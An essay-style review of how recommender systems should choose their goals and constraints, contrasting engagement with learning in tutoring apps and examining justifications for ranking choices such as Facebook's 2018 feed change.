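Askarbekuly and colleagues compared three recommenders on about 5,700 NamazApp learners for two weeks. One gave everyone the same sequence, designed by the app's team. Another used collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories chose. The third recommended items according to the outcomes they teach. Collaborative filtering did best on retention, measured as sessions per learner, but the fixed sequence produced the highest mastery. An A/B test judged on retention would therefore have picked a different recommender from one judged on mastery. Askarbekuly and colleagues caution that establishing significant differences would take a larger trial, so the result illustrates a conflict between retention and mastery more than it proves one.

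CK-12's tutor has far more data, and Schmucker and colleagues used records from a million students to estimate the effects of some 43,000 hints, definitions and other kinds of help that it shows after a wrong answer. The help that most improved students' second attempts at a question was not always the best for later questions. The researchers therefore designed a system that chooses, for each question, whether to learn from success on the second attempt or from results over the whole session. In a live test covering 166,000 sessions, it significantly improved students' results compared with choosing help at random. Personalising the help added little beyond finding what worked best for students in general. All these results were measured inside the tutor. A session normally ends after ten correct answers, so even completion partly reflects what students know.

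Use and learning can also rise together. Chung and colleagues tested their Python system in a five-month course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and chatbot, but the system chose the order of problems for a random half, and the rest followed a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Among the 770 students in the analysis, the adaptive order raised scores on a final written exam taken without digital devices by 0.15 SD, with a wide margin of error (about 0.02 to 0.28). The gain was 0.22 SD for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python.

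Both groups solved about the same number of problems. Students given the adaptive order spent more time and made more attempts, which statistically accounts for nearly all of the gain, though other differences between students could explain part of the link between the extra work and the gain. In this study, extra time probably meant extra effort, because students had to solve each problem before moving on, could not copy and paste, and got no answers from the chatbot until they had made a serious attempt.

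*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. It compared three versions of a tutoring system on 80 students, who received credit for effort and could choose how long to work. The version with the highest test scores also kept students working significantly longer than the next-best version. But the overall difference in test scores could be due to chance (p = 0.084).

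Together, these trials suggest that engagement helps when learners are working on suitable problems. They do not show that learners will learn from anything that keeps them on the app.

### Learning as the objective, with two constraints

A learning service should therefore make learning its objective and treat persistence and accuracy as constraints. Persistence here means continuing to the end of a course, or coming back to a hard problem, and does not depend on how many minutes people spend. The following hypothetical service can offer three versions of a course, and people who quit gain nothing:

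| Version | Share who finish | Gain for finishers | Average gain for all who start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 80% | 10 points | 8 points |
| Moderate | 70% | 20 points | 14 points |
| Severe | 30% | 50 points | 15 points |

If the service tests only the learners who finish, the severe version looks far better than the others. Counting everyone who starts removes most of this apparent advantage, but the severe version still scores slightly higher because it teaches a few people a great deal, although the rest drop out. Requiring at least 60% of learners to finish rules out the severe version, and the moderate version then ranks first.

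If the service instead added completion to the score and valued each extra percentage point at more than 0.6 points of learning, the gentle version would score highest, although people learn little more than half as much from it as from the moderate one. A constraint avoids this because completion above 60% adds nothing to the score. The service should also check completion separately for beginners, because an overall average can hide a low rate among them.

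A service can also meet such a constraint without making the work easier. At the start of another physics course, an instructor working with Deslauriers and colleagues spent 20 minutes explaining why active classes feel less effective than they are. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students reported that their view of active learning had improved. There was no comparison group, and some students might have changed their minds anyway, since students quickly come to like active learning once they see results, according to Harvard's own news report. Still, a service can easily explain why a problem is hard, and an early test would let learners see their progress for themselves.

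Accuracy has to be a constraint because learners can't be expected to spot errors in a subject they don't yet know. A clear lesson with a wrong formula might produce a large gain on a quiz that contains the same mistake. Chung and colleagues applied this constraint before their recommender chose any problems. A language model drafted the practice problems, a program checked that each solution passed its tests, and a teaching assistant reviewed every problem before it entered the collection.

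### Streaks and popular but shallow courses

A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used an app. Bringing people back every day is a success if the objective is engagement, but for learning, a streak is useful only as a way to keep people from quitting, and it can encourage lessons that teach little. Late at night, a learner with a long streak to protect will probably choose the quickest lesson available, which may cover a skill they have nearly mastered. At the learning rate used earlier, a problem on a skill with an estimated mastery of 0.95 has an expected gain of 0.0075, a twelfth of the gain from a skill at 0.40.

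Game-like features can make practice more appealing. In *Who Benefits, and When?* (2026), students described doing a lot of extra mathematics on an AI platform with quests, levels and mini-games, and one said that it "didn't feel like studying". Interviews can't establish whether the games caused them to learn more. A service could test whether streaks improve learning by switching them off for a random group and, some weeks later, giving everyone an unaided test, including those who had stopped using the app. In the meantime, it could count a day towards the streak only if the learner worked on something they had not mastered, and allow days off so that one missed evening doesn't lead people to quit.

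Popular but shallow courses are a harder case. Suppose nearly everyone finishes a course and rates it highly, but their test scores rise by only 2 points. A more demanding course on the same subject has lower ratings, and only 65% of learners finish it, but those who do gain 15 points each. Ranking by popularity, ratings or completion would put the first course on top. The demanding course should come first because it meets the 60% completion floor and raises scores by an average of nearly 10 points across everyone who starts it.

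If only 40% of people finished the demanding course, the average gain would still be 6 points, but the minimum completion rate would exclude it and put the shallow course first. People would then learn a good deal less. The service might do better to split the demanding course into shorter parts, or to offer the shallow one as an introduction and measure what people have learned by the end of both.

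Ratings are not enough to identify shallow courses. Chung and colleagues based their Python lessons on an online course and cite its average rating of 4.9 out of 5 as evidence of its quality. The course may well be excellent, but its rating doesn't prove that, since the Harvard students preferred the lectures from which they learned less.

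## Should the goal depend on the kind of service?

Plays and thumbs-up ratings are a tolerable guide for a film service, but a teaching service that relied on them would often recommend the wrong lesson. This doesn't yet show that the two should pursue different goals, because they could pursue the same goal and measure it in different ways. The argument for different goals has five premises:

1. People rely on a service for a particular purpose.
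2. A proxy such as watch time tracks that purpose well in some services and badly in others.
3. People can judge some goods before they use them, some only afterwards, and some never.
4. Mistakes cost more in some services than in others, and sometimes other people bear the cost.
5. Some users, such as pupils and children, can't easily leave.

Therefore, the argument concludes, the objective or at least the constraints should vary between services. Each premise faces a serious objection.

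### What people rely on a service for

*Recommendations with a Purpose* (Jannach and Adomavicius, 2016) proposed describing a recommender system at four levels: goal, purpose, task and metric. A music company's goal might be revenue. The purpose of its recommender could then be to keep subscribers renewing, and its task could be to find artists they don't know but would probably like. The metrics could be the accuracy and novelty of the suggestions and the number of renewals. Researchers have concentrated on tasks and metrics. About 85% of the 63 long papers from two years of the ACM RecSys conference used a measure of accuracy.

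A service may have several purposes, not just the one that the premise implies. Jannach and Adomavicius point out that "find good items" on a film site may mean entertainment for the viewer and more engagement for the company. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) adds that the operator's intended aim may differ from its stated one, that the law may require another, and that there may be an ideal aim for any service of that type. In one of the paper's examples, an operator promises relevant search results but secretly designs its search engine to protect a political party.

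The relevant purpose is the one users reasonably rely on, which usually comes from what the operator tells them. If a partisan search engine hides relevant pages, the public can complain because the operator promised relevance. Similarly, a company that sells exam preparation can't excuse useless lessons by saying its real business is advertising.

This reply works only for services that make a promise, and many promise little. Users' purposes also change within a single site. Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, note that an Amazon shopper who has just started looking may want alternatives to the product on the screen, while one who has nearly decided may want accessories for it. Phillips-Brown imagines a child who searches for "hurricanes" out of general curiosity, a purpose that doesn't settle whether a page on how hurricanes form should rank above one on Hurricane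 Katrina. Knowing a service's purpose therefore narrows the choice of goal a great deal for an exam course but hardly at all for a general video feed.

### Spheres with their own norms

Political philosophy offers another reason to respect differences between services. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer argued that a society consists of separate spheres, each with its own goods and its own principle for distributing them. *Sphere transgressions* (Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon, 2024) summarizes his view that medical care should depend on need, jobs on merit, and ordinary commodities on free exchange. Walzer thought it unjust for money to buy political power, but he did not think it unjust in itself for some people to have more money than others.

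Helen Nissenbaum's related theory of privacy, contextual integrity, holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. For example, a patient can tell a doctor things that the doctor may not pass on to the patient's employer. These norms serve the context's purpose, which *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) describes as roughly why the context exists in society. In health care, the purposes might include keeping people healthy, finding new treatments and training staff.

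Walzer's idea would imply that a recommender system should not rank a video high in a chemistry course or among the answers to a medical question just because it amuses people. Applying the idea to the order of items in a feed extends it beyond its established uses. According to Stevens and colleagues, Jeroen van den Hoven and Nissenbaum used Walzer's work mainly to assess the movement of data between spheres. Stevens and colleagues use it to criticize the expansion of large technology companies into fields such as health and education.

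Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued in *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, that search engines systematically give some sites prominence at the expense of others. Granka (2010), in *Politics of Search*, credits them with being among the first to explain the problems of letting the market shape search engines. Introna and Nissenbaum were concerned with which sites people could find on the web as a whole, and they did not propose a separate goal for each kind of service.

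Short-video feeds haven't had centuries to develop shared norms, as schools and hospitals have. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) also acknowledges that a social norm may describe what people conventionally expect, what they morally ought to do, or both. A feed that is hard to put down isn't acceptable just because everyone expects it to be that way. The idea of spheres helps explain why a school app shouldn't copy an entertainment app's goal, but it helps much less in choosing the entertainment app's goal.

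### When users' reactions are good evidence

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) concludes that no single set of metrics will suit every recommender. Evidence on films and lessons supports this conclusion. Improvements to Netflix's recommendations raised both viewing and thumbs-up ratings, whereas Harvard students felt they had learned more from the lectures in which they had learned less.

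But proxies can vary in accuracy as much within a service as between services. Twitter users liked their engagement-based feed overall but not its political tweets. Stray and colleagues add that if older people read more slowly, a measure based on reading time will overstate how satisfied they are. A critic can say that the remedy in all these cases is a better proxy, not a different goal, and this is largely right. The failures of engagement show that it can't be the measure everywhere, but services could still share one goal and measure it in different ways. The case for different goals has to rest on the other premises.

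Economists distinguish experience goods, such as films, from search goods and credence goods. Buyers can judge a search good before buying it, for example by checking a hotel room's price and location. They can't judge a credence good even after using it, at least without expert help. A patient who recovers after taking a remedy usually can't tell whether the remedy worked or the illness passed on its own.

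Services differ in whether a recommender can learn from its mistakes through user feedback. Viewers stop watching a dull film, which gives the system evidence that its recommendation was wrong. But many patients who take a useless remedy will recover anyway, and the high ratings they give it out of gratitude will move it up the list.

Phillips-Brown gives a starker example: in December 2016, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a neo-Nazi page that denied it. Google explained that its algorithms calculate how relevant a page is to a query, and a page denying the Holocaust is relevant to that question. But people who sincerely ask it are less able to recognize a false answer, so their clicks can't correct the ranking. A search engine that aims for truth as well as relevance would rank such a page much lower. Google has since stopped listing the page for that query.

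Services don't fit neatly into the three groups, because a single item can have qualities from all three. People can check a film's length in advance and find out whether it's entertaining as they watch, but most will never know whether its history is accurate. New evidence can also change what people can judge. Reviews let them assess a film before seeing it, and a test can show students what a lesson taught them. A recommender should therefore rely on users' reactions for the qualities that users can judge, and on other evidence for the rest.

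### Costly mistakes and captive users

The cost of mistakes affects how sure a service should be before it recommends something. Suppose that an item brings a benefit b if it is sound and a cost c if it is not, and that p is the probability that it is sound. Showing it is worthwhile on average if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means:

p > c / (b + c)

For a film, a good evening might do the viewer about as much good as a wasted one does harm. Then b and c are both 1, and the system should recommend the film if the viewer is more likely than not to enjoy it. If a wrong medical answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should show an answer only if it is more than 95% likely to be right.

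The threshold also depends on whose harm the service counts. If only 1 of those 19 units of harm falls on the person searching and the other 18 fall on their child, a system that counts only the searcher's harm will again accept anything above 50%. A service can also harm people who have never used it. Stray and colleagues give the example of recommendations that send large numbers of people to a formerly obscure place.

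A critic might answer that these harms depend on the item, not the service. A stunt video on an entertainment app can injure people who copy it, while a bad lesson in watercolours does little harm. The constraint should therefore depend on the item, so that a medical claim must meet the same standard in a comedy feed as in a health app. Setting one standard for a whole service is a reasonable shortcut for a health app, where almost every item makes a medical claim, but not for a large video site.

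Whether users are captive matters because dissatisfied people normally put pressure on a service by leaving. A pupil can't leave an app that the school has assigned, and may log in every day only because the timetable requires it. Stevens and colleagues describe how technology companies increasingly influence what and how pupils learn, for instance by training teachers to use their tools. These companies may lack teaching expertise and are not accountable in the way a public body is.

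Teachers and parents can complain on children's behalf, which gives pupils some protection. But teachers often depend on the app's own reports of progress, and Stevens and colleagues note that schools and policymakers have themselves sought digital solutions. Many adults can't easily leave a site either, because their friends or customers all use it. That is a reason to protect those adults too, and it doesn't weaken the case for protecting pupils.

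High stakes and users who can't easily leave are more direct reasons to constrain a recommender than to change its goal. An operator could keep almost any goal and add a rule that health claims must be accurate, or that a school app must not prolong sessions.

### One goal everywhere

The main alternative is to give every service the same goal, recommending what users would choose on reflection, and to change only the proxy for it. Much of the reasoning for this view comes from *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on second-order preferences, which are preferences about which desires to have or act on. It quotes an example from the philosophers Schuster and Lazar, in which someone is susceptible to headlines about what a 1990s celebrity looks like now but would prefer not to be. Clicks would show only the susceptibility, so a recommender that served second-order preferences would almost certainly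 have to ask users what they want. *Recommended Selves* argues that the recommender should also explain to users why they see what they see.

This approach has real advantages. Nobody has to decide whether a site counts as educational. It also accounts for the use of different measures, since most students want lessons that teach and most patients want treatments that work, which makes tests and expert ratings better proxies for the same goal. For most people, the two approaches would produce similar rankings. They differ in cases such as these:

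| User | First item if the goal is the service's purpose | First item if the goal is the user's reflective preference |
|---|---|---|
| Retired person learning Spanish purely for pleasure | Practice on the verbs they get wrong | A song they will enjoy |
| Film viewer who has resolved to watch more documentaries | The thriller they would enjoy most | A documentary |
| Voter who wants news only from their own side | An important story from a reliable source | A story that favours their side |
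| Pupil who has concluded that algebra is pointless | The next algebra problem | Something other than algebra |

The single goal seems better for the retired learner and the film viewer, who are making reasonable decisions about their own time. It is less convincing for the voter. *Lecture II* (2024), a philosophical lecture on the distribution of attention, argues that if many of the goods at stake are collective, giving individuals more choice may make the problem worse. An informed electorate is a collective good, and a one-sided feed may do little harm to each voter but great harm to the country. When researchers re-ranked Twitter feeds by stated preference, people saw fewer tweets from the other side. The school should take a 12-year-old pupil's considered view of algebra into account, but that view shouldn't determine what it teaches.

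Defenders of the single goal could reply that the voter and the pupil would choose differently if they knew more. But a survey can't measure what people would want if they were better informed, so someone has to guess, and the guess will probably reflect that person's own idea of what is good for voters and pupils. Stray and colleagues similarly argue that no method of combining many people's preferences is free of value judgements, because someone must first decide which outcomes people may express preferences about and whose preferences count.

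Even ordinary reflective preferences are hard to collect, because they change and people have to keep updating their settings. *Compass* (2026) describes a browser extension that prompts people to reflect on their preferences while they scroll YouTube Shorts, then steers YouTube's algorithm by simulating engagement that matches their answers. But people's satisfaction with such tools is poor evidence that the tools work. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving users controls made them more satisfied with a system, even though the controls had random effects.

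Most people will never state a preference, so a service needs a default goal. The purpose people came for is usually the best available guess at what they want on reflection. This suggests a compromise between the two views, in which the service's purpose should set the default and adults should be able to change it for themselves. Constraints should protect children, third parties and anyone who relies on claims they can't check.

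### Three mixed cases

Suppose a clip of a chemist dropping sodium into water appears in a feed of songs and jokes. People opened the feed to be amused, so enjoyment is a reasonable goal, whether or not the clip teaches them anything. A chemistry course should rank the same clip by how well pupils can explain the reaction afterwards, which may put it below a duller one. Neither service should recommend a clip that tells people to mix bleach and vinegar to clean a bath, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas.

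Satire is harder to handle because its effect depends on what readers take it to be. An invented story about a tax on dogs is harmless to people who know the site is satirical, but if someone shares a screenshot without the site's name, others may take the story for news. Stray and colleagues describe inferring how a particular user will relate to an item as an open challenge. A rule based on the author's intention would exempt the screenshot, while one based only on accuracy would demote the original joke. The service could instead recommend satire freely when its source is visible. When the source is missing, the service could add the site's name back, or stop recommending the item if comments show that many readers believe it.

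The third case is a pupil who has done an hour of algebra and wants a break. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) presents a mathematical model, related to Kleinberg's, in which each user has a "type" that represents their intention in a session and can change from one session to the next. The user's thoughtful side decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and the impulsive side decides for how long.

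In this model, a pupil's decision to take a break may be sensible even if the break lasts too long. If the pupil has a one-in-twenty chance of stopping after each clip, the break will last 20 clips on average, even if the pupil meant to watch three. A learning app could offer ten minutes of something amusing that ends by itself, or suggest that the pupil put the phone down. During a lesson, the teacher should decide when the break comes.

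### Switching by service, topic, purpose or age

A company that serves several purposes needs a rule for when to change its goal or constraints. There are four main possibilities, which companies can combine:

| Basis for switching | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | YouTube Kids, a separate app for children | Users can know which rules apply | Too coarse for a mixed feed |
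| Topic | Facebook's treatment of health and politics | Stricter rules apply where mistakes cost most | Classifiers make errors |
| Declared purpose | TikTok's STEM feed | Users choose for themselves | Most users declare nothing |
| Age | TikTok's default setting for under-18s | Protects people who are least able to protect themselves | Requires the company to know users' ages |

Facebook's decision to give comments and similar interactions more weight in its feed shows why a company might treat topics differently. According to *Recommender System Objectives*, a set of University of Toronto lecture slides, the most successful political posts after the change were polarizing, and some parties deliberately made their messages much more negative. Facebook eventually reversed the change for politics and health.

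Topic is still only a rough guide to what people need. Stray and colleagues note that a post about football may be an invitation to watch a match together or a report on players' injuries. Classifiers also tend to be less accurate on less popular topics.

TikTok launched its STEM feed in the United States in 2023, as a separate tab for videos about science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Users show their purpose by opening the tab. Two outside organizations, Common Sense Networks and the Poynter Institute, check whether videos are suitable and reliable. When TikTok brought the feed to Europe in 2024, it turned the tab on by default for users under 18, so the design combines purpose, topic and age. But a separate tab changes only which videos are eligible. If the system ranks them by predicted engagement, a video of a spectacular explosion may still come first even if it teaches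 nothing.

Stray and colleagues suggest channels built around more specific goals, such as learning to play the guitar. A guitar channel could rank lessons by whether learners can later play the piece each one teaches, which would change the ranking objective as well as the videos available.

Age is a good reason for stricter constraints but a poor basis for choosing the goal, since a 15-year-old may be looking for music rather than studying, and a 40-year-old may be preparing for an exam. The most workable approach is probably to choose the goal based on the service and the user's declared purpose, and the constraints based on topic and age.

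### Paternalism and the power to classify

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Many of the proposed constraints are not paternalistic. Demoting posts that promote a false cure protects the children of people who might believe them, and ordering course material by how much it helps students learn gives them what they signed up for.

Stray and colleagues raise a much harder case, in which a system can infer that someone has an eating disorder and research shows that dieting videos harm people with that disorder. They ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to refuse to show the videos when the person asks for them. The request may be a symptom of the illness, which would make it weaker evidence of what the person wants on reflection. But the inference may be wrong, and it requires the company to judge people's health from their private behaviour.

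A less intrusive remedy is to limit how many such items a user sees, since an endless stream of dieting videos may do harm that a single video would not. Stray and colleagues describe a method that measures the proportion of "unhealthy" items shown to the most exposed users and penalizes the recommender if it is high. Suppose that dieting videos make up 4% of the average feed but 60% of the feeds of the most exposed 1% of users. The average would hide the problem, but the penalty addresses it without diagnosing anybody. In tests, the method reduced the share of such items both on average and in the worst cases. An adult with a good reason to see more, such as a dietitian, could ask the service to lift the limit.

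Someone still has to decide which items count as unhealthy, or as satire, science or medical advice. The operator has the best data but may profit from a label that lets it rank by engagement. Creators have an incentive to claim that their work suits as many people as possible. Paid raters often disagree about contested categories. When a service has few items, editors can label them. For example, Sweden's public broadcaster asks its editors to rate each story's importance, public-service value and lifespan.

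A site with billions of videos has to use a model, and even a fairly accurate one will make many mistakes when the category is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 videos make medical claims, and the model catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It will flag 180 videos correctly and 490 wrongly. If the service demotes every flagged video that doesn't come from a medical institution, most of the demoted videos will have made no medical claim. If a flag only triggers a closer check, the errors will do much less damage, provided the check happens before the videos spread and creators can appeal.

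## How ranking choices are justified

A company can pick a good goal and still have no right to impose it on millions of people. Suppose a social app scores each post by the minutes it expects a user to watch, plus a weight c times the chance that the user will comment. It predicts 2 minutes and a 0.5% chance of a comment for a repair video, and half a minute and a 5% chance for a post that picks a political fight. When c is 10, the repair video ranks higher, with a score of 2.05 to the political post's 1.00. When c is 50, the political post ranks higher, with 3.00 to 2.25. The order changes when c is about 33, so someone has to decide whether to set c above or below that.

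In January 2018, Facebook stopped treating time spent as a measure of success and turned to engagement such as comments, according to Axios' *Facebook chooses friends over publishers* (2018). *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports that Facebook judged the results using points, with 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment.

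The philosopher Seth Lazar asks three questions about any use of power: what it is for, how its holders exercise it, and who gave them the right to it. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) argues that using power wisely is not enough to give someone the right to hold it. Companies and their critics offer seven main justifications for ranking choices, and most of them address only one of these questions.

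### "The system only shows people what they want"

A company that applies the same formula to every post, whoever wrote it, keeps its opinions of the authors out of the feed. This kind of neutrality is a good reason not to boost posts by the company's owner or by a party it favours.

User behaviour alone can't determine how much weight a ranking should give to comments, because watching and commenting are both things users do, and they can favour different posts. Fortune (2018) reported that Mark Zuckerberg wrote that year that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find "relevant content" to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". The ranking changed because the company changed its goal, not because users wanted something different.

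In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, Lazar (2024) doubts that a neutral baseline exists. Even a noticeboard outside a village shop amplifies the notices on it, compared with having no board. A platform that claims not to direct users' attention would have to describe a feed free of its own influence, and it is hard to say what that would be.

The claim is less convincing because, in two studies, feeds based on people's own choices differed from those that engagement ranking produced. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that news feeds curated by young adults resembled the engagement-maximizing feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), feeds ranked by values that participants had chosen were uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. Defenders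 can reply that behaviour is better evidence than stated wishes, but the company still chooses which to use.

Comments are also an ambiguous sign of approval. Hagey and Horwitz describe a BuzzFeed list of things white people say, which drew 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports a field experiment in which Facebook ads displaying opposing comments drew significantly more interactions and link clicks than ads displaying supportive ones.

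### Consent and user control

Users accept a platform's terms, can leave, and can often adjust what they see. Users who understand a setting and choose it have little reason to complain about its effect on their own feed. For example, in *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) told Facebook users who feared losing posts from pages they followed that they could mark those pages "See First".

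Lazar gives two reasons why users' consent does little to justify ranking choices. People consent meaningfully only if they have a reasonable alternative, and giving up digital services altogether is too great a sacrifice to count as one. Users also can't consent on behalf of other people who are harmed. After Facebook changed its ranking, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. If that made Polish politics nastier, it affected people who had never opened Facebook.

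Controls can help the people who use them. In a test of *Compass*, a browser extension that steers YouTube Shorts by users' own reflections, feeds contained more of what people had asked to see, and people spent a larger share of their viewing time on it. Interviewing people about what they want is less dependable. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds built from interviews with feeds that people specified by hand. Participants did not prefer the interview feeds overall, but they were more likely to strongly like or dislike them.

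A company that uses user control to justify its ranking choices should show that people understand the setting, that it works, and that many people use it. Typically only one or two percent of users adjust a control, so user control can rarely justify a default, such as the weight given to comments.

### The owner's editorial freedom

One view is that a platform's owner may decide what to rank highly, as a newspaper editor decides what goes on the front page. Editors don't consult readers first, and few people would want a government to choose instead. When many owners have different ideas of what matters, readers can choose between them. On this view, Facebook may favour conversation over video just as a magazine may favour fiction over news. The US constitution protects some choices of this kind.

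Work by the law scholar Natali Helberger supports this freedom, at least for news organizations. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), she argues that there is "no gold standard" for a news recommender, because theories of democracy expect different things of citizens. She does not discuss weights on comments, so the last column below is an inference from her descriptions of each type.

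| Theory of democracy | What a news recommender should do | Likely view of a higher weight on comments |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Follow readers' own interests, while covering the main political issues at election time | Acceptable if readers can change it |
| Participatory | Represent society's main viewpoints in proportion and encourage people to take part | Welcome if all groups join in |
| Deliberative | Give different views equal space and invite calm, reasoned exchange | Good only if the comments are reasoned |
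| Critical | Bring minority and marginalised voices to people's attention | Doubtful, because posts that already draw crowds would gain most |

The democratic theories lead to different recommendations even for a reader who looks only at celebrity news. A liberal recommender would follow that preference, provided the reader could find out enough to vote. A participatory one would nudge the reader towards some political news, and a deliberative one would use data about the reader's opinions to find an article that challenged them. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) concludes that media companies should choose among these models according to their own mission.

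That argument is good for a newspaper with a declared mission and several rivals, but weaker for a dominant platform. Helberger notes that even in liberal theory, concentrated power over opinion is a serious threat. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local community forums, compared with the previous six months. Topix's former chief executive said Facebook had been its main source of traffic.

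An owner who appeals to a mission should follow it even when doing so hurts the business. Facebook's record is mixed. Zuckerberg predicted that people would spend less time on the site, and they did. But the internal documents show that Facebook also wanted to stop a decline in comments and other engagement, a motive it publicized less. In 2020, when staff proposed extending a fix for false and divisive content, Zuckerberg was unwilling to launch the extension if it materially reduced the interactions the company was counting. Editorial freedom may entitle a company to make such a choice, but that doesn't mean the choice was good for anyone else.

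### Public-service missions

Public broadcasters have editorial freedom within a purpose set by charter or law. The BBC's charter requires it to inform, educate and entertain. German broadcasting law requires ZDF, a national public broadcaster, to contribute to the free formation of opinion and to serve society's democratic, social and cultural needs. Helberger considers the deliberative recommender realistic for such broadcasters but unlikely to appear on social media.

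A public-service mission limits the reasons a broadcaster can give for its ranking choices. The BBC could not justify giving comments more weight merely by saying that this brings people back more often, and licence-fee payers could cite the charter if it tried. But the mission is too broad to determine how much weight comments should get, and Partnership on AI reported after its 2020 workshop that engagement dominated recommendation in practice even at the BBC. Sweden's public broadcaster has gone further in applying its mission to ranking, by having editors score each story's public-service value.

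### Expert judgement

Experts may know things about a feed's effects that users can't observe. Zuckerberg justified Facebook's 2018 feed change by citing research that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. If that is true, a user who happily watches videos all evening might still be better off with a different feed.

Experts are usually better at identifying a problem than at saying how much of something is enough. The News Quality Initiative, which brings together panels of journalists and technologists, found that four outlets had supplied 85 of 100 articles ranked in the top five of a local news feed for Des Moines, Iowa. The initiative called for more variety but did not say how many outlets would be acceptable. Similarly, psychologists might establish that replies from friends make people less lonely, but not how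 many quarrels between strangers would be acceptable in exchange.

Research cited to support a ranking change also has to be about the behaviour that the change rewards. Studies of conversations between friends are weak evidence for promoting a politician's page when strangers argue on it. Facebook sensibly responded to this problem by weighting interactions between friends differently from those between strangers, but its own data scientists still warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. A company that cites experts when it launches a change should also listen when they report that it has gone wrong.

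### Benefit shown by experiment

A randomised experiment can support a ranking choice without requiring anyone to trust the company's motives or an expert's reputation. For instance, the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is good evidence for moving hostile political posts down a feed. Similar evidence that giving comments more weight improved users' lives would be a strong argument for doing so.

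Facebook's results for its new ranking depended on what it measured. Tests in August 2018 showed that the ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using the site each day, but in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had got worse.

An ordinary A/B test can also miss how authors adapt to the ranking. If publishers start provoking arguments to get comments, their posts reach both the test and comparison groups, so the difference between the two feeds may hardly change.

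To detect this, researchers have to look at the whole platform over time. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) used posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and predicted from earlier trends what would have happened without the 2018 change. The political share of posts was 15.5% above the prediction in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth, although the number of political posts hardly changed. If 18 of every 100 posts had been political beforehand, a 15.5% rise in their share with no change in their number would mean that non-political posts fell from 82 to about 69.

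Zaman and colleagues attribute this to Facebook filtering out non-political posts that drew little engagement. But they counted what pages published, not what users saw, so owners of non-political pages may instead have posted less once fewer people saw their work. Elections, the pandemic and Facebook's other changes may also have affected the result.

Even a perfect experiment could not determine which outcomes matter. If giving comments more weight in the ranking made most users slightly happier but exposed a few to serious abuse, the average effect on users would not show whether this trade-off was fair.

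### Decision by the affected public

Lazar's question about who has the right to decide is hardest for a private company to answer. One solution is to give a representative group of the people affected time to learn about the subject, and then ask them. Most real attempts at this have dealt with rules about content, not ranking weights.

In 2022 Meta hired a consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team, to run assemblies of Facebook users. According to Meta's *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation*, 257 people in Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States considered climate posts that may mislead but contain no claim that fact-checkers could disprove. Over three days they heard from experts on climate misinformation, free expression and Meta's existing policies. The assemblies were consultative, so Meta was free to ignore the results. Meta (2022) said that the results "helped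 inform" its approach but did not specify what it had changed.

A Canadian assembly was more independent of the companies. *That Time When 42 Random Canadians Tried to Fix the Internet* (Johnson and MacLeod, 2026) describes how 42 randomly selected people spent more than 40 hours on harmful speech and false information online, and agreed on 43 recommendations, including a duty of care for platforms. One member, the software developer Fauzia Bajwa, had opposed anonymity but changed her mind when others explained why they needed it for their safety. A quick survey would have recorded only her original opinion. Johnson and MacLeod helped organize the assembly, so their praise for it is not independent. A 2024 bill drew on the assembly's report but died in January 2025, when the prime minister resigned and Parliament was suspended.

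Other proposals deal more directly with ranking. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) proposes having citizens score news stories for public value and using the scores to re-rank them, which could identify stories that people consider important but would not click on. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a daily ballot on temporary priorities, such as more local news. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand et al., 2025) proposes giving users and other affected groups decision-making power over every aspect of a recommender's design. None of these proposals includes results from a working platform.

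A company could ask a panel how much weight its ranking should give to comments. It would show the panel the feeds produced by weights of 10 and 50, together with evidence on anger and satisfaction, and promise to follow the panel's decision or explain publicly why it had not. The panel should include people who don't use the service but are affected by it. Even then, the panel's approval could not justify a ranking that most people enjoy but that drives a minority off the platform.

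### The duty to explain

Outsiders need enough information to test whichever justification a company relies on. Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can find out whether its holders are using it properly. Companies that govern what people see therefore owe explanations to the political community, not just to a user whose post has disappeared. The position of one post rarely matters much, but the combined effect of billions of ranking decisions does, so explaining the system is more urgent than explaining each result.

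The explanation should let a reasonably competent citizen learn which rules the system applies, what evidence it uses and who made the decisions. It should also show whether a slightly different choice would have produced very different results. In the example, the company would have to disclose that the political post overtakes the repair video when the weight passes 33.

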